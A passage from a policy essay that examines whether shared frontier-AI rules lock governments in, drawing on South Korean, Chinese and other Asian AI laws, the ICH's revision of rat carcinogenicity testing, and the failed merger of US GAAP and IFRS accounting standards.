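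Some Korean companies complained about Korea going first. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) describes a survey in which 98 percent of 101 AI start-ups had no system for complying. Lim Jung-wook, co-head of the Startup Alliance, asked, "Why do we have to be the first to do this?" The start-ups worried mainly about labelling AI content and about high-impact AI, the Korean category for systems used in areas such as energy, hiring and lending. None of them is likely to train a model using close to 10²⁶ operations.

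American industry groups objected too. CCIA (2025) criticised the draft decree's rules on transparency and high-impact AI. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, listed compute thresholds among the law's "blunt obligations" in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). Park says the government considered American companies' views carefully because of the military alliance, possible trade disputes and Korea's need for access to their technology.

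Trade pressure of this kind could do Korea real harm, but Korea faces it for having rules at all, rather than for having rules that differ from other countries'. ITIF objects to Korea's threshold, the part of the shared design that governments have copied most exactly. Dropping the threshold would please ITIF, so the pressure makes the design easier to leave.

The ministry did give businesses some relief by issuing guidelines that narrow the definition of high-impact AI, largely excluding systems in which a person makes the final decision. It left the frontier duties mostly unchanged, which Park attributes to the small number of developers they affect. The EU made a similar choice in its Digital Omnibus. The Korean case supports the simpler explanation that governments give relief where many companies have to comply.

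### A threshold that Korea can change by decree

The Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, so the Korean government can change it without a vote in the National Assembly. Park wants the government to reconsider the current figure of 10²⁶ because it doesn't count the computing power that models use when answering. Raising the threshold alone would save developers little, as in the earlier Californian example.

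Attempts to suspend the law have failed. A bill to delay enforcement for three years did not get through committee in 2025. That December, the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The grace period then gave companies much of what they had asked for. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 mainly promote AI, through measures such as public procurement and support for research institutes, as described in 머니투데이's *경력단절·지방 중기 재직자도 AI 취약계층…AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

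Some newer proposals would make the law stricter. Legislators introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, much as the EU's AI Office can designate models. Another would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents may do.

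The presidential council took a more cautious line on 6 November, deciding that ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). It made an exception for misuse that threatens people's lives or basic rights and that existing laws can't deal with. Ten days later, a lawyer quoted in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) complained that it was still unclear which companies had which duties. She also thought the law lacked procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

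This makes Korea a useful test case for the lock-in argument. If the government came to prefer another threshold but kept 10²⁶, a slow legislature couldn't be the reason. The council complains in its action plan that the Act's regulatory provisions lack "international consistency", so officials may well cite consistency with other countries as a reason. But they would also need to show that a different number would put Korea at a disadvantage, which is doubtful while no developer has to comply with the present one.

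### China's approval rules and voluntary frameworks

China issued its main binding rules for generative AI in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first company safety policy. The rules took effect that August. They require a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register its model and pass a security assessment before release. The provider must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values" and avoids discrimination. This is closer to licensing than to the shared design, though it mainly targets content. Zhang and colleagues, who favour compulsory safety frameworks in China, concede that the existing rules mostly deal with content and security rather than catastrophes.

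Chinese authorities take catastrophic risk seriously. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. The national emergency plan issued that February lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

So far, the most detailed Chinese texts on these dangers are voluntary. TC260, a national standards committee, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and updated it in 2025. It warns about weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 for developers to copy. Under this framework, a developer adds safeguards and oversight when a model approaches a "yellow line". Crossing a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to acquire, can lead to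 limits on further development or release. These thresholds and responses are very similar to those in Western companies' frameworks.

| | South Korea | China, binding rules | China, voluntary texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Systems at 10²⁶ operations that meet two more conditions | Generative AI services that could influence or mobilise the public | Companies that choose to take part |
| Published framework | Not required | Not required | The Shanghai framework offers a model |
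| Risk assessment | Throughout the system's life | Before release | Throughout the model's life |
| Incidents | Monitoring and response system | Reporting required | Guidelines for emergency response |
| Sanction | Orders, then a fine of up to 30 million won | Release depends on passing the assessment | None |

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, and five others signed an updated version in July 2025. The signatories promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. However, Concordia found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations, and that none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without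 releasing the results.

Some accounts make China look closer to the shared design. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, claims that the TC260 framework has a special tier for systems near 10²⁶ operations. Zhang and colleagues describe a grading system based on a model's use, scale and level of intelligence, and mention no such number. The GCSP piece is more convincing on its main point, that major powers worry about the same few catastrophes, but governments can share that worry without adopting the same duties.

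China could also adopt more of the design without giving up its own. Zhang and colleagues recommend making safety frameworks compulsory, and regulators could ask for one as part of the existing assessment. Chinese developers could then use much of the same document in Europe.

### Japan, India and Vietnam

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on government guidance, cooperation with companies and international norms. Park describes it as a soft-law approach, used instead of regulation and penalties to encourage AI development. This fits Japan's earlier role in the voluntary Hiroshima Process.

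India's AI governance guidelines, issued on 5 November 2025, leave AI to sector regulators and to existing laws on subjects such as data protection and consumer rights. In the passages Park quotes, the government says a separate AI law is unnecessary "given the current assessment of risks", which leaves it free to decide otherwise later.

India's government is familiar with capability thresholds and if-then commitments. Ashwini Vaishnaw, its minister for electronics and information technology, wrote a foreword to the second International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which was due to feature at India's AI summit that February. He described both measures as practical ways to reduce severe failures, but added that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready, and that fair access to computing power and data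 is also essential.

Vietnam passed an AI law on 10 December 2025. It took effect on 1 March 2026, replacing AI provisions in another law that had come into force only two months earlier. Park groups it with the EU and Korean laws because it applies one set of rules to many different uses of AI. But it mainly resembles Europe's rules for high-risk systems, which isn't enough to say that Vietnam has adopted the frontier duties. The quick replacement shows that a government can easily change new AI rules before companies and officials have built much around them.

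### Staying out and leaving

Japan and India show that a government can do without the shared design. This doesn't mean that a government which already has the design could easily leave it, because only a government that leaves has to bear the burden of changing.

The coordination game can illustrate this. Suppose six governments share a rule worth 10 and a seventh has a different rule worth 13. All seven agree on these values, changing rules subtracts 1 from a government's payoff, and *b*, the compatibility benefit from each other government with the same rule, is 0.6. The outsider gets 13 by keeping its own rule and 10 + 3.6 − 1 = 12.6 by joining the six, so it stays out. A member gets 10 + 3 = 13 by staying and 13 + 0.6 − 1 = 12.6 by switching to the outsider's rule, so it stays in. The outsider and the member therefore keep different rules even though they have the same preferences and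 the same *b*.

We can still infer something about *b* from the outsider's choice. If *b* were 1, joining would be worth 15 and the outsider would join. Governments that stay out therefore either gain little from matching the others or value the shared rule less.

Japan and India probably lose little by staying out of the shared rules. A developer has little reason to withhold a model from a country with looser requirements, and Japanese and Indian officials can read the frameworks that companies publish for California. But they can't read the confidential incident reports that go to EU and California authorities, so they may learn of an accident later than other governments do.

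Waiting also lets Japan and India adopt an improved version of the design later without having to replace an older one, but until then they have no binding frontier duties of their own. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

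## International drug testing rules as a precedent for lock-in

Drug regulators have shared testing rules since the 1990s. At least twice, they have revised a rule after scientists came to doubt the test it required. One of those revisions took more than a decade, so it is a good case to examine for lock-in.

### How the ICH makes a rule

In the 1980s, companies that wanted to sell a medicine in Europe, Japan and the United States had to repeat many slow and expensive procedures for each regulator, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. In April 1990, regulators and industry associations from the three regions met in Brussels and founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), so companies have helped to write the rules from the start. *ICH*, a page by the German drug regulator BfArM, lists the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Commission and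 Japan's health ministry as the founding authorities.

The ICH has issued about 70 guidelines. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, describes a formal procedure with five steps:

1. A group of experts from regulators and industry agrees on a draft.
2. The ICH's members endorse the draft, and then its regulators do.
3. Each regulator consults people in its own region, and the experts revise the text.
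4. The regulators adopt the final version.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect at home.

Regulators that belong to the ICH must implement its guidelines, according to ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers. A company can then run each test once and use the results with all of them. It submits the results in the Common Technical Document, a standard layout for applications. The FDA notes that regulators in all ICH regions accept the electronic version. Each regulator still decides whether to approve the drug.

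### Two years of dosing rats

The ICH's guideline S1 covers tests for cancer risk, which companies generally have to run on drugs that patients will take for six months or longer. In the main test, rats receive the drug for two years and pathologists then look for tumours. Planning, running and reporting one study can take four years and requires 500 to 700 rats, according to *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* (Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues, 2024), a commentary by industry members of the ICH's expert group.

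The design dates from the 1960s. *Prediction of the Carcinogenic Potential of Human Pharmaceuticals* describes considerable scientific doubt about its reliability, since too many drugs produce tumours in rats, possibly just because the animals receive high doses for so long. For example, Eli Lilly's osteoporosis drug Forteo caused bone cancer in rats, which halted clinical trials in 1998. Monkey studies suggested that the danger was specific to rodents, whose skeletons grow throughout life. The drug reached the American market in 2002 with restrictions, which the FDA relaxed in 2020 after studies of patients found no such risk.

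Experts were already debating the value of lifetime rodent studies when they wrote the first S1 guidelines in the 1990s. ICH's *Proposed Change to Rodent Carcinogenicity Testing of Pharmaceuticals* (2016) reports that a proposal to drop the mouse as a second species did not win enough support. In 1997 regulators compromised by letting companies replace one of the two lifetime studies with a shorter test, often in genetically modified mice.

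The case for skipping some rat studies came from industry. In 2010, researchers at an American company reported on 60 of its drugs, and in 2011 a larger group published an analysis of 182 compounds from 13 companies. The larger group looked for three warning signs: suspicious tissue changes in a six-month rat study, hormonal effects and damage to genes. Of the compounds with none of these signs, 82 percent produced no tumours in the two-year study. The researchers doubted that the tumours in the other 18 percent mattered for humans.

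### Testing whether regulators could skip the test

The ICH began revising the guideline in 2012. In August 2013, its experts started a prospective study to test whether the predictions would hold for drugs whose rat studies were unfinished, and whether different regulators would reach the same conclusions.

A company would send a regulator a document that predicted the result of a planned or ongoing rat study and explained whether the study was worth running. The participating regulators would each judge the document without knowing the company or the drug. When the rat study ended, the regulators would compare its result with the prediction. They agreed not to let any company skip its rat study on the basis of these documents.

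*ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 45 drugs. Regulators from the United States, the EU and Japan took part throughout, and those from Canada and Switzerland joined later. The last two rows of the table cover drugs for which at least one regulator agreed with the company that the rat study could be skipped.

| Regulators' view before the result | Drugs | Unanimous | Tumours | No tumours | Unclear |
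|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to cause cancer in humans | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain, so the rat study is useful | 18 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Likely to cause tumours in rats but not humans | 12 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Unlikely to cause tumours in either | 12 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

The regulators unanimously agreed that the rat study was unnecessary for 12 drugs, or 27 percent of the total. Skipping those studies would have spared roughly 6,000 to 8,400 rats. The share among all new drugs could be lower, because companies chose which drugs to submit and the ICH particularly wanted drugs for which they thought the study was unnecessary.

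The predictions were better at identifying safe drugs than at forecasting particular tumours. One heart drug looked harmless in advance but caused uterine cancer in rats at about twice the exposure expected in patients. It had increased uterine weight in the six-month study, but neither the company nor the regulators recognised this as a warning.

The ICH published a draft revision in May 2021 and adopted the final text on 4 August 2022 (ICH, *Testing for Carcinogenicity of Pharmaceuticals*, 2022). A company can now argue that a rat study would add nothing, using six kinds of evidence that include the drug's biological target and its effects on hormones and the immune system. Switzerland put the revision into effect on the day it was adopted, the United States in November 2022 and the EU in March 2023, according to ALTEX, a journal on alternatives to animal experiments.

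### A faster change to heart tests

The ICH's guideline E14, from May 2005, covers drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors measure the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover electrically, and correct it for heart rate. A drug that lengthens the interval can cause a fatal arrhythmia. E14 led regulators to require a dedicated "thorough QT" study in healthy volunteers for most new drugs. *FDA's insights* explains that the study was designed to rule out an average increase of 10 milliseconds, and that some volunteers took a drug known to lengthen the interval to show that the study could detect the change.

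The test rarely missed a dangerous drug, but it raised false alarms and was expensive. The alternative was to measure the interval in volunteers during the first human trials and model how it changed with the drug's concentration in their blood. In 2015, researchers tried this on six drugs, five of which were known to lengthen the interval, and classified all six correctly, according to *Leveraging model-informed approaches for drug discovery and development in the cardiovascular space*. That December, the ICH accepted such modelling as evidence for regulatory decisions.

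The ICH made this change in a question-and-answer document, without replacing the guideline. Companies could still run the old study, so existing evidence kept its value. In August 2020 the ICH proposed further answers on combining laboratory and human data. *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations* (Lester, 2021) describes these as part of an evolution that streamlined drug development.

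Both guidelines required agreement among the same founding regulators. The ICH accepted the new heart method within a year of the 2015 study, but the rat revision took eleven years from the 2011 analysis, so the need for agreement alone can't explain the delay. Researchers could test the heart method in a short human trial, whereas each prediction about rats took years to check.

### What slowed the rat revision

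The timetable also suggests that reaching agreement was a fairly small part of the delay. The ICH took about 15 months to turn a published draft into a final text. Most of the nine years after August 2013 was spent collecting predictions and waiting for the results of rat studies. The experts had expected to gather about 50 documents in two years. After roughly two years they had 25, about a third of the number of rat study plans the FDA had received in that time, according to a status report (ICH, 2016). *4th Status Report* (van der Laan, Bourcier and colleagues, 2021) records that the experts extended the collection period to December 2017 and that the regulators had all 45 rat study reports by June 2021.

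Companies had little reason to take part in the trial period, because a good prediction didn't excuse them from the rat study. The regulators could have encouraged more to join by granting some exemptions, but the FDA (2013) considered experience from the trial period critical to revising the rule.

The regulators' caution was partly justified. For seven of the drugs that companies thought could skip the study, every regulator disagreed with the company, and three of those studies showed tumours or had unclear results. Which regulators wanted more evidence generally varied from drug to drug, so no single government was delaying the others. In two early disputes, experts within the same agency disagreed. This looks more like scientific uncertainty than governments trapped in a rule they all wanted to leave.

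But requiring several regulators to agree did have a measurable effect. For 24 of the 45 drugs, at least one regulator would have let companies skip the rat study, but all of them agreed on only 12. For the other 12, a company seeking approval everywhere would still have had to run the study. Vahle and colleagues stress that the new guideline leaves this problem in place, because a single regulator can still make a company run the study.

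A regulator that dropped the test alone would therefore have achieved little. *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity* (Laan, 2023) reports that the industry proposal was received positively in the EU. If the EU had accepted it in 2011, companies that also wanted American and Japanese customers would still have used the rats and spent the money. In the earlier coordination game, a government that left by itself at least got the better rule, but here most of the benefit would have come only when the other regulators dropped the test too.

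This is a real form of lock-in, though the evidence doesn't show that it caused most of the delay. The lock-in may also weaken with experience. According to Lhasa Limited's *Insights From The Experts*, Todd Bourcier, who worked on the revision for the FDA, described the consistency in 22 later cases that two or more agencies had reviewed as encouraging.

### Did harmonization lower the standard?

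The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed made a different complaint in *Progress, Innovation and Regulatory Science in Drug Development* (2002). They argued that regulators and companies in the ICH used the language of innovation and scientific progress to justify weaker toxicology standards, and that patients were unlikely to benefit. On this view, the danger of a shared rule is that the industry helps to write it and then every country adopts it.

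The 1997 cancer guideline makes the charge plausible. Europe, Japan and the United States had all expected long studies in two rodent species, and the ICH let companies do a long study in only one. The process was also hard for outsiders to check. RAPS once called the ICH "something of an opaque organization" because it did not release minutes or transcripts of its meetings.

The ICH argues in the guideline that the second study added little. Six surveys of drug data found very few cases in which mouse tumours alone had led a regulator to act, and mice develop liver tumours so easily that the results can mislead. According to the surveys, mouse data may still have contributed to some decisions. Fewer tests don't necessarily mean less safety, and the ICH later added a demanding test, in E14, that most new drugs had to pass. The surveys are reasonable evidence for the 1997 change, but they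 can't rule out that a second long study would have caught a dangerous drug approved since then.

### The American steps since 2022

The United States has since tried to move away from animal testing faster. According to *Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure supporting the ICH S1B(R1) weight of evidence*, the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which Congress passed in December 2022, lets companies use alternatives to animal tests to show that a drug is safe and effective. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal tests for monoclonal antibodies, a class of protein drugs, and some other medicines.

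A large regulator can evidently change its own policy without waiting for the rest of the ICH. But the law allows alternatives to animal testing without requiring the FDA to accept any particular one, and a company that satisfies the FDA without animal studies may still need them for Europe or Japan. It isn't clear how many animal studies the American changes have prevented.

The ICH adopted the new cancer guideline four months before the law passed, so the law didn't produce that change either. The FDA's *CDER Conversation* nevertheless presented the guideline as part of the agency's own effort to reduce animal use. For the rat study, the joint route has so far produced the clearer result, since several major regulators now offer the same exemption.

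### One dossier and the AI rules

Departing from the ICH's rules is expensive because companies build one body of evidence for several regulators, each of which can keep a drug off its market. Suppose a rat study costs 100 and three regulators accept it. If one stops asking for it, the company still pays 100 because the other two require it. If one asks for a different study at the same price, the company pays 200. Most of the money and time goes into the studies rather than the paperwork, which the shared format reduces.

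Frontier AI rules create only a weak version of this lock-in. Like drug test results, one safety framework can serve several governments, but a company can add a chapter to it much faster than it can run a two-year rat study. Neither the three states nor the EU requires a company to prove to an official that a model is safe before releasing it. China's security assessments come closer, but other governments don't rely on the results.

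The closest parallels to the drug testing rules are the Illinois audits, which other states could choose to recognise, and the state clauses that accept federal incident reports. Incident reports are too short to make leaving a shared rule expensive. Audits could matter more if several governments depended on the same one, especially if they expanded it from checking a company's promises to testing its models. If those governments also made the tests a condition of release, dropping them in one state would save developers almost nothing, and requiring different tests there could double the work.

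## Why US and international accounting standards never merged

Accounting is a harder case for the view that shared rules spread. Companies based in the United States prepare their accounts under US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP), written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). More than 100 countries require or allow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in London. The two boards spent over a decade trying to merge their rules, with support from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. They produced nearly identical standards on revenue, but their rules still differed on much else.

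### The plan to merge

The FASB and IASB met in Norwalk, Connecticut, on 18 September 2002 and promised in *The Norwalk Agreement* to make their standards "fully compatible as soon as is practicable" and to keep them that way. According to the Journal of Accountancy, people generally took this to mean that a company following US GAAP would also comply with IFRS, even if the texts weren't identical.

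FASB and IASB's next plan, *A Roadmap for Convergence between IFRSs and US GAAP* (2006), was more ambitious. Where both boards had a poor rule, they would write a better one together instead of reconciling the old ones. They listed eleven such areas, including revenue, leases and financial instruments. The targets for 2008 were modest. For leases, the boards only had to decide whether to start a project.

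Foreign companies listed in the United States had to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP, showing what their profit and equity would have been under the American rules. Under the plan, if the boards made measurable progress on convergence, they hoped to end this requirement by 2009 for companies using IFRS.

### Recognition before the merger

The SEC began accepting IFRS accounts from foreign companies before convergence was complete. *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008), a rule the SEC adopted in 2007, let these companies file IFRS accounts without reconciling them to US GAAP. They had to follow the IASB's own text, not a national variant, and an auditor had to confirm that they had. EU countries already accepted US GAAP accounts from foreign companies, according to the SEC's *Roadmap for the Potential Use of Financial Statements* (2008), so recognition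 was mutual.

Some investors and analysts warned the SEC that the change would probably slow convergence and might halt it. The SEC replied that investors' demand for comparable accounts would keep the boards working together. But it also said the change could work slightly against convergence. Some foreign companies might have chosen the IFRS options closest to US GAAP just to avoid an extra line in the reconciliation, and they would no longer have that reason.

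The critics' logic was sound. Suppose a company spends 100 on its IFRS accounts and 10 on reconciling them to US standards. Merging the two systems would save it 10, but if the SEC already accepts its IFRS accounts without reconciliation, a merger saves it nothing. Recognition removed most of the cost of having two systems without changing either one, as the converter did in the coordination game.

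For foreign companies, that cost was fairly small to begin with. The SEC estimated that dropping the reconciliation would save each company 132 hours on its annual report, or about $40,000 in outside fees and 33 hours of staff time. Companies that commented thought the estimate was too low. About 140 of the 1,100 foreign companies filing with the SEC already used IFRS, and the SEC expected many more to do so as Canada and Israel adopted it.

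Investors who had used the reconciliation to compare foreign and American profits now had to estimate the differences themselves. They still had a reason to want the standards merged, but foreign companies had lost most of theirs.

### Eight days in October 2008

The financial crisis then showed how quickly a powerful user could change the international rules. Banks had to report many of their traded assets at market value, so if a bond bought for 100 fell to 70, the bank reported a loss of 30. US GAAP let banks move such assets into another category in some circumstances, which could keep later price falls out of their profits. IFRS didn't, and European governments complained that their banks were at a disadvantage.

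EU finance ministers demanded equal treatment on 7 October. On 13 October, after requests particularly from the EU, the IASB changed the rule without its usual consultation (IAS Plus, *IAS 39/IFRS 7*). The EU's accounting advisers approved the change the next day, also without consulting the public (EFRAG, *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments*). A committee of member states backed it unanimously on 15 October (IAS Plus, *EC Declaration on IAS 39 and IFRS 7*, 2008). The European Commission said banks could use the new option in their accounts for the third quarter, which had already ended (press release, republished by Mondo Visione, 2008). In a sample of 219 European banks, about a third used it extensively.

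This was nominally convergence, since the IASB had copied an American option, but it also gave Americans a reason to doubt the IASB's independence. Later that month the Commission asked for three more changes, according to IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008). An IASB member told a meeting in London that the board would make no further changes without due process and coordination with FASB, The Accountant reported. In 2009, under renewed pressure from European politicians, the IASB split the rewrite of its financial instrument rules into stages so that companies could use the first part that year. This probably made it harder to write the rules jointly with FASB.

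FASB also came under political pressure during the crisis, so Americans who objected to the events of October 2008 might have objected less to political interference itself than to interference by foreign politicians.

### Why the United States stayed out

American interest in IFRS initially survived the crisis. The SEC published its roadmap on 21 November 2008, five weeks after the EU's intervention, though the commissioners had voted to propose it in August. Under the plan, they would decide in 2011 whether to make American companies use IFRS from 2014, depending on milestones such as better standards, secure funding for the IASB and training for accountants and investors. Some of the largest American companies could switch early if IFRS was the most common system in their industry.

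The SEC expected an early switch to cost about $32 million per company, or $3.5 billion for the roughly 110 companies that might qualify, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Mary Schapiro, President Obama's choice to lead the SEC, brought up the cost at her confirmation hearing, Mondaq reports. The cost per company was about 800 times what the SEC had estimated a foreign company would save in fees each year. The two figures measure different things, but they help explain why American companies didn't press for a merger.

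The SEC's estimate may have been high, or at least unrepresentative of smaller companies. The staff of the IFRS Foundation (2012), the IASB's parent body, cited a study of 146 Canadian companies in which 66 percent had budgeted less than 500,000 Canadian dollars for the change. In Brazil, 77 percent of companies surveyed spent less than $1 million. The foundation wanted the United States to adopt international standards, so it had a reason to show that the change was affordable. Yet its staff conceded that the short-term benefits might be smaller for the United States, because American standards already had a solid reputation abroad. A company that raised its money from American investors had little to gain from switching, even if the cost was low.

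Control over the standards was another obstacle. The SEC oversees FASB directly, but it acknowledged in 2007 that the IASB would treat the SEC's opinion as one of many. Americans held three of the 15 seats on the IASB in 2012. The vast majority of those who commented to the SEC's staff did not want IFRS to have direct authority in the United States, and preferred that FASB endorse each standard, as the EU does through its own procedure. Americans were also reluctant to fund the IASB. The IFRS Foundation expected about £1.3 million from American sources in 2012, while a share based on the size of the US economy would have been just over £4 million.

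American law had also come to depend on US GAAP. According to the Journal of Accountancy, requiring IFRS might have needed new federal and state legislation. IFRS bans "last in, first out", a way of valuing inventory that lowers taxable profit when prices rise. American tax law generally allows the method only if a company also uses it in its accounts, so moving to IFRS could have raised some companies' taxes.

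Investors and the SEC were to some extent waiting for each other, as Farrell and Saloner describe. Investors who bought only American shares were reluctant to learn IFRS until the SEC had decided, while the SEC's staff were studying whether investors were ready. But this waiting was a fairly small obstacle compared with the lack of a clear benefit.

The SEC missed its 2011 date. In February 2012 a staff member said a decision was "a few months away", according to Clark Schaefer Hackett's *SEC staff issues final report but IFRS decision still to come*. The staff published their final report that July, but it did not recommend whether, how or when to adopt IFRS, as the law firm Cahill's *SEC Staff Publishes Final Report on Work Plan Regarding Incorporating IFRS into* (2012) notes. The report, the SEC's *Work Plan for the Consideration of Incorporating International Financial Reporting Standards*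 (2012), said the commissioners would first need more analysis of the "threshold policy question" of whether the change would be good for American markets and investors. The commissioners never required IFRS.

### How three joint rules turned out

The IFRS Foundation's staff warned in October 2012 that a decade of convergence could give way to "a new period of divergence". The boards finished their remaining large projects over the next few years and did not adopt another plan to merge their standards.

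| Subject | Final standards | How close they are |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Both in May 2014 | Nearly the same |
| Leases | IASB in January 2016, FASB in February 2016 | Similar balance sheets, different yearly costs |
| Credit losses | IASB in July 2014, FASB in June 2016 | Different losses on the first day of a loan |

The two boards' revenue standards use the same five steps to decide when a company has earned its money, but a few differences remain. For instance, both require a company to think it "probable" that the customer will pay, but "probable" means more likely than not under IFRS and something closer to "likely", a higher threshold, under US GAAP.

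Both boards made companies show most long leases as debts. Under US GAAP, a company that rents an office for three years at $100 a year normally reports a cost of $100 each year. Under IFRS, the same company reports more than $100 in the first year and less in the last, because it treats part of the rent as interest on a debt that shrinks over time.

The two sets of standards differ most on credit losses. For example, suppose a bank lends $10,000 for five years, to be repaid at the end. It estimates a 1 percent chance of default each year, or 5 percent in total, and expects to lose 40 percent of the money if the borrower defaults. We ignore interest to keep the sums simple.

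- **IFRS:** the bank at first counts only defaults that might happen in the next 12 months, so it records a loss of 1% × 40% × $10,000 = $40.
- **US GAAP:** the bank counts defaults over the whole life of the loan, so it records 5% × 40% × $10,000 = $200.

A year later the borrower is still paying, but the bank now estimates a 2 percent chance of default in each of the four remaining years. Because the risk has risen significantly, IFRS now also requires an allowance for expected losses over the rest of the loan's life. Under both systems the bank needs an allowance of 8% × 40% × $10,000 = $320, so it adds $280 under IFRS and $120 under US GAAP. The total is the same, but the bank recorded more of it a year earlier under US GAAP.

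No single figure for the first day's loss can satisfy both rules. Frontier AI rules rarely conflict this way, because a developer can usually meet a looser rule by following a stricter one. Differences between AI rules should therefore cost less than those between accounting rules, so governments have less to gain by removing them.

### What separates accounting from drug testing

The American market was large enough for most American companies to raise money at home. Investors and foreign companies bore most of the cost of having two accounting systems, while American companies would have paid for the switch. In drug testing, by contrast, the companies paid for the differences between regulators and helped to write the common rules.

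| | Market size | Acceptance of work done for others | Who pays for differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug regulators | Companies need several large markets | Shared test data, but separate approvals | Companies selling in several markets |
| The SEC | Large enough for most American companies | Foreign companies' IFRS accounts | Mostly investors since 2007 |
| US states | Large, but Congress can override them | Federal standards, in limited cases | The leading developers |
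| US federal government | Large, and home to most leading developers | No settled rule on state or European documents | The same developers, as domestic companies |
| EU | Large, but most leading developers are foreign | No automatic acceptance of American frameworks | Mostly American developers |

The states most resemble the drug regulators in who pays for compliance, since the same few companies must comply everywhere and lobby in each capital. But duplicate paperwork costs AI companies far less than duplicate tests cost drug companies, so AI companies have less reason to insist on identical rules.

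The federal government is more like the SEC. It has a large market of its own and, as Drezner would expect, little need to accept a rule it dislikes. Unlike the SEC, it has domestic companies that want a merger, but only of the states' rules with one another. That helps explain why Congress has spent more time on preempting state rules than on matching the European Code.

American companies bear most of the cost of the EU having different AI rules, so European voters have little reason to object. The EU also has more control than it had over accounting standards in 2008, because it writes its own AI rules and doesn't have to press an outside board to change them.

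Mutual recognition could weaken lock-in among all of these governments. If California accepted European risk assessments, the compatibility benefit *b* of identical texts would shrink, and either government would lose less by changing its own rule. The SEC's requirement for an auditor's confirmation is a useful model, and OpenAI's 2025 proposal to California had no such safeguard.

A government can also use the threat of withdrawing recognition as leverage. In September 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, warned that the agency might review its 2007 decision if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", according to Thomson Reuters' *Chair Paul Atkins SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies Use of Global Accounting*. If the SEC reversed that decision, companies such as Shell and Rio Tinto could have to reconcile their accounts again, although they have no control over how other countries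 fund the board. A developer that relied on California's acceptance of its European documents would face the same risk.
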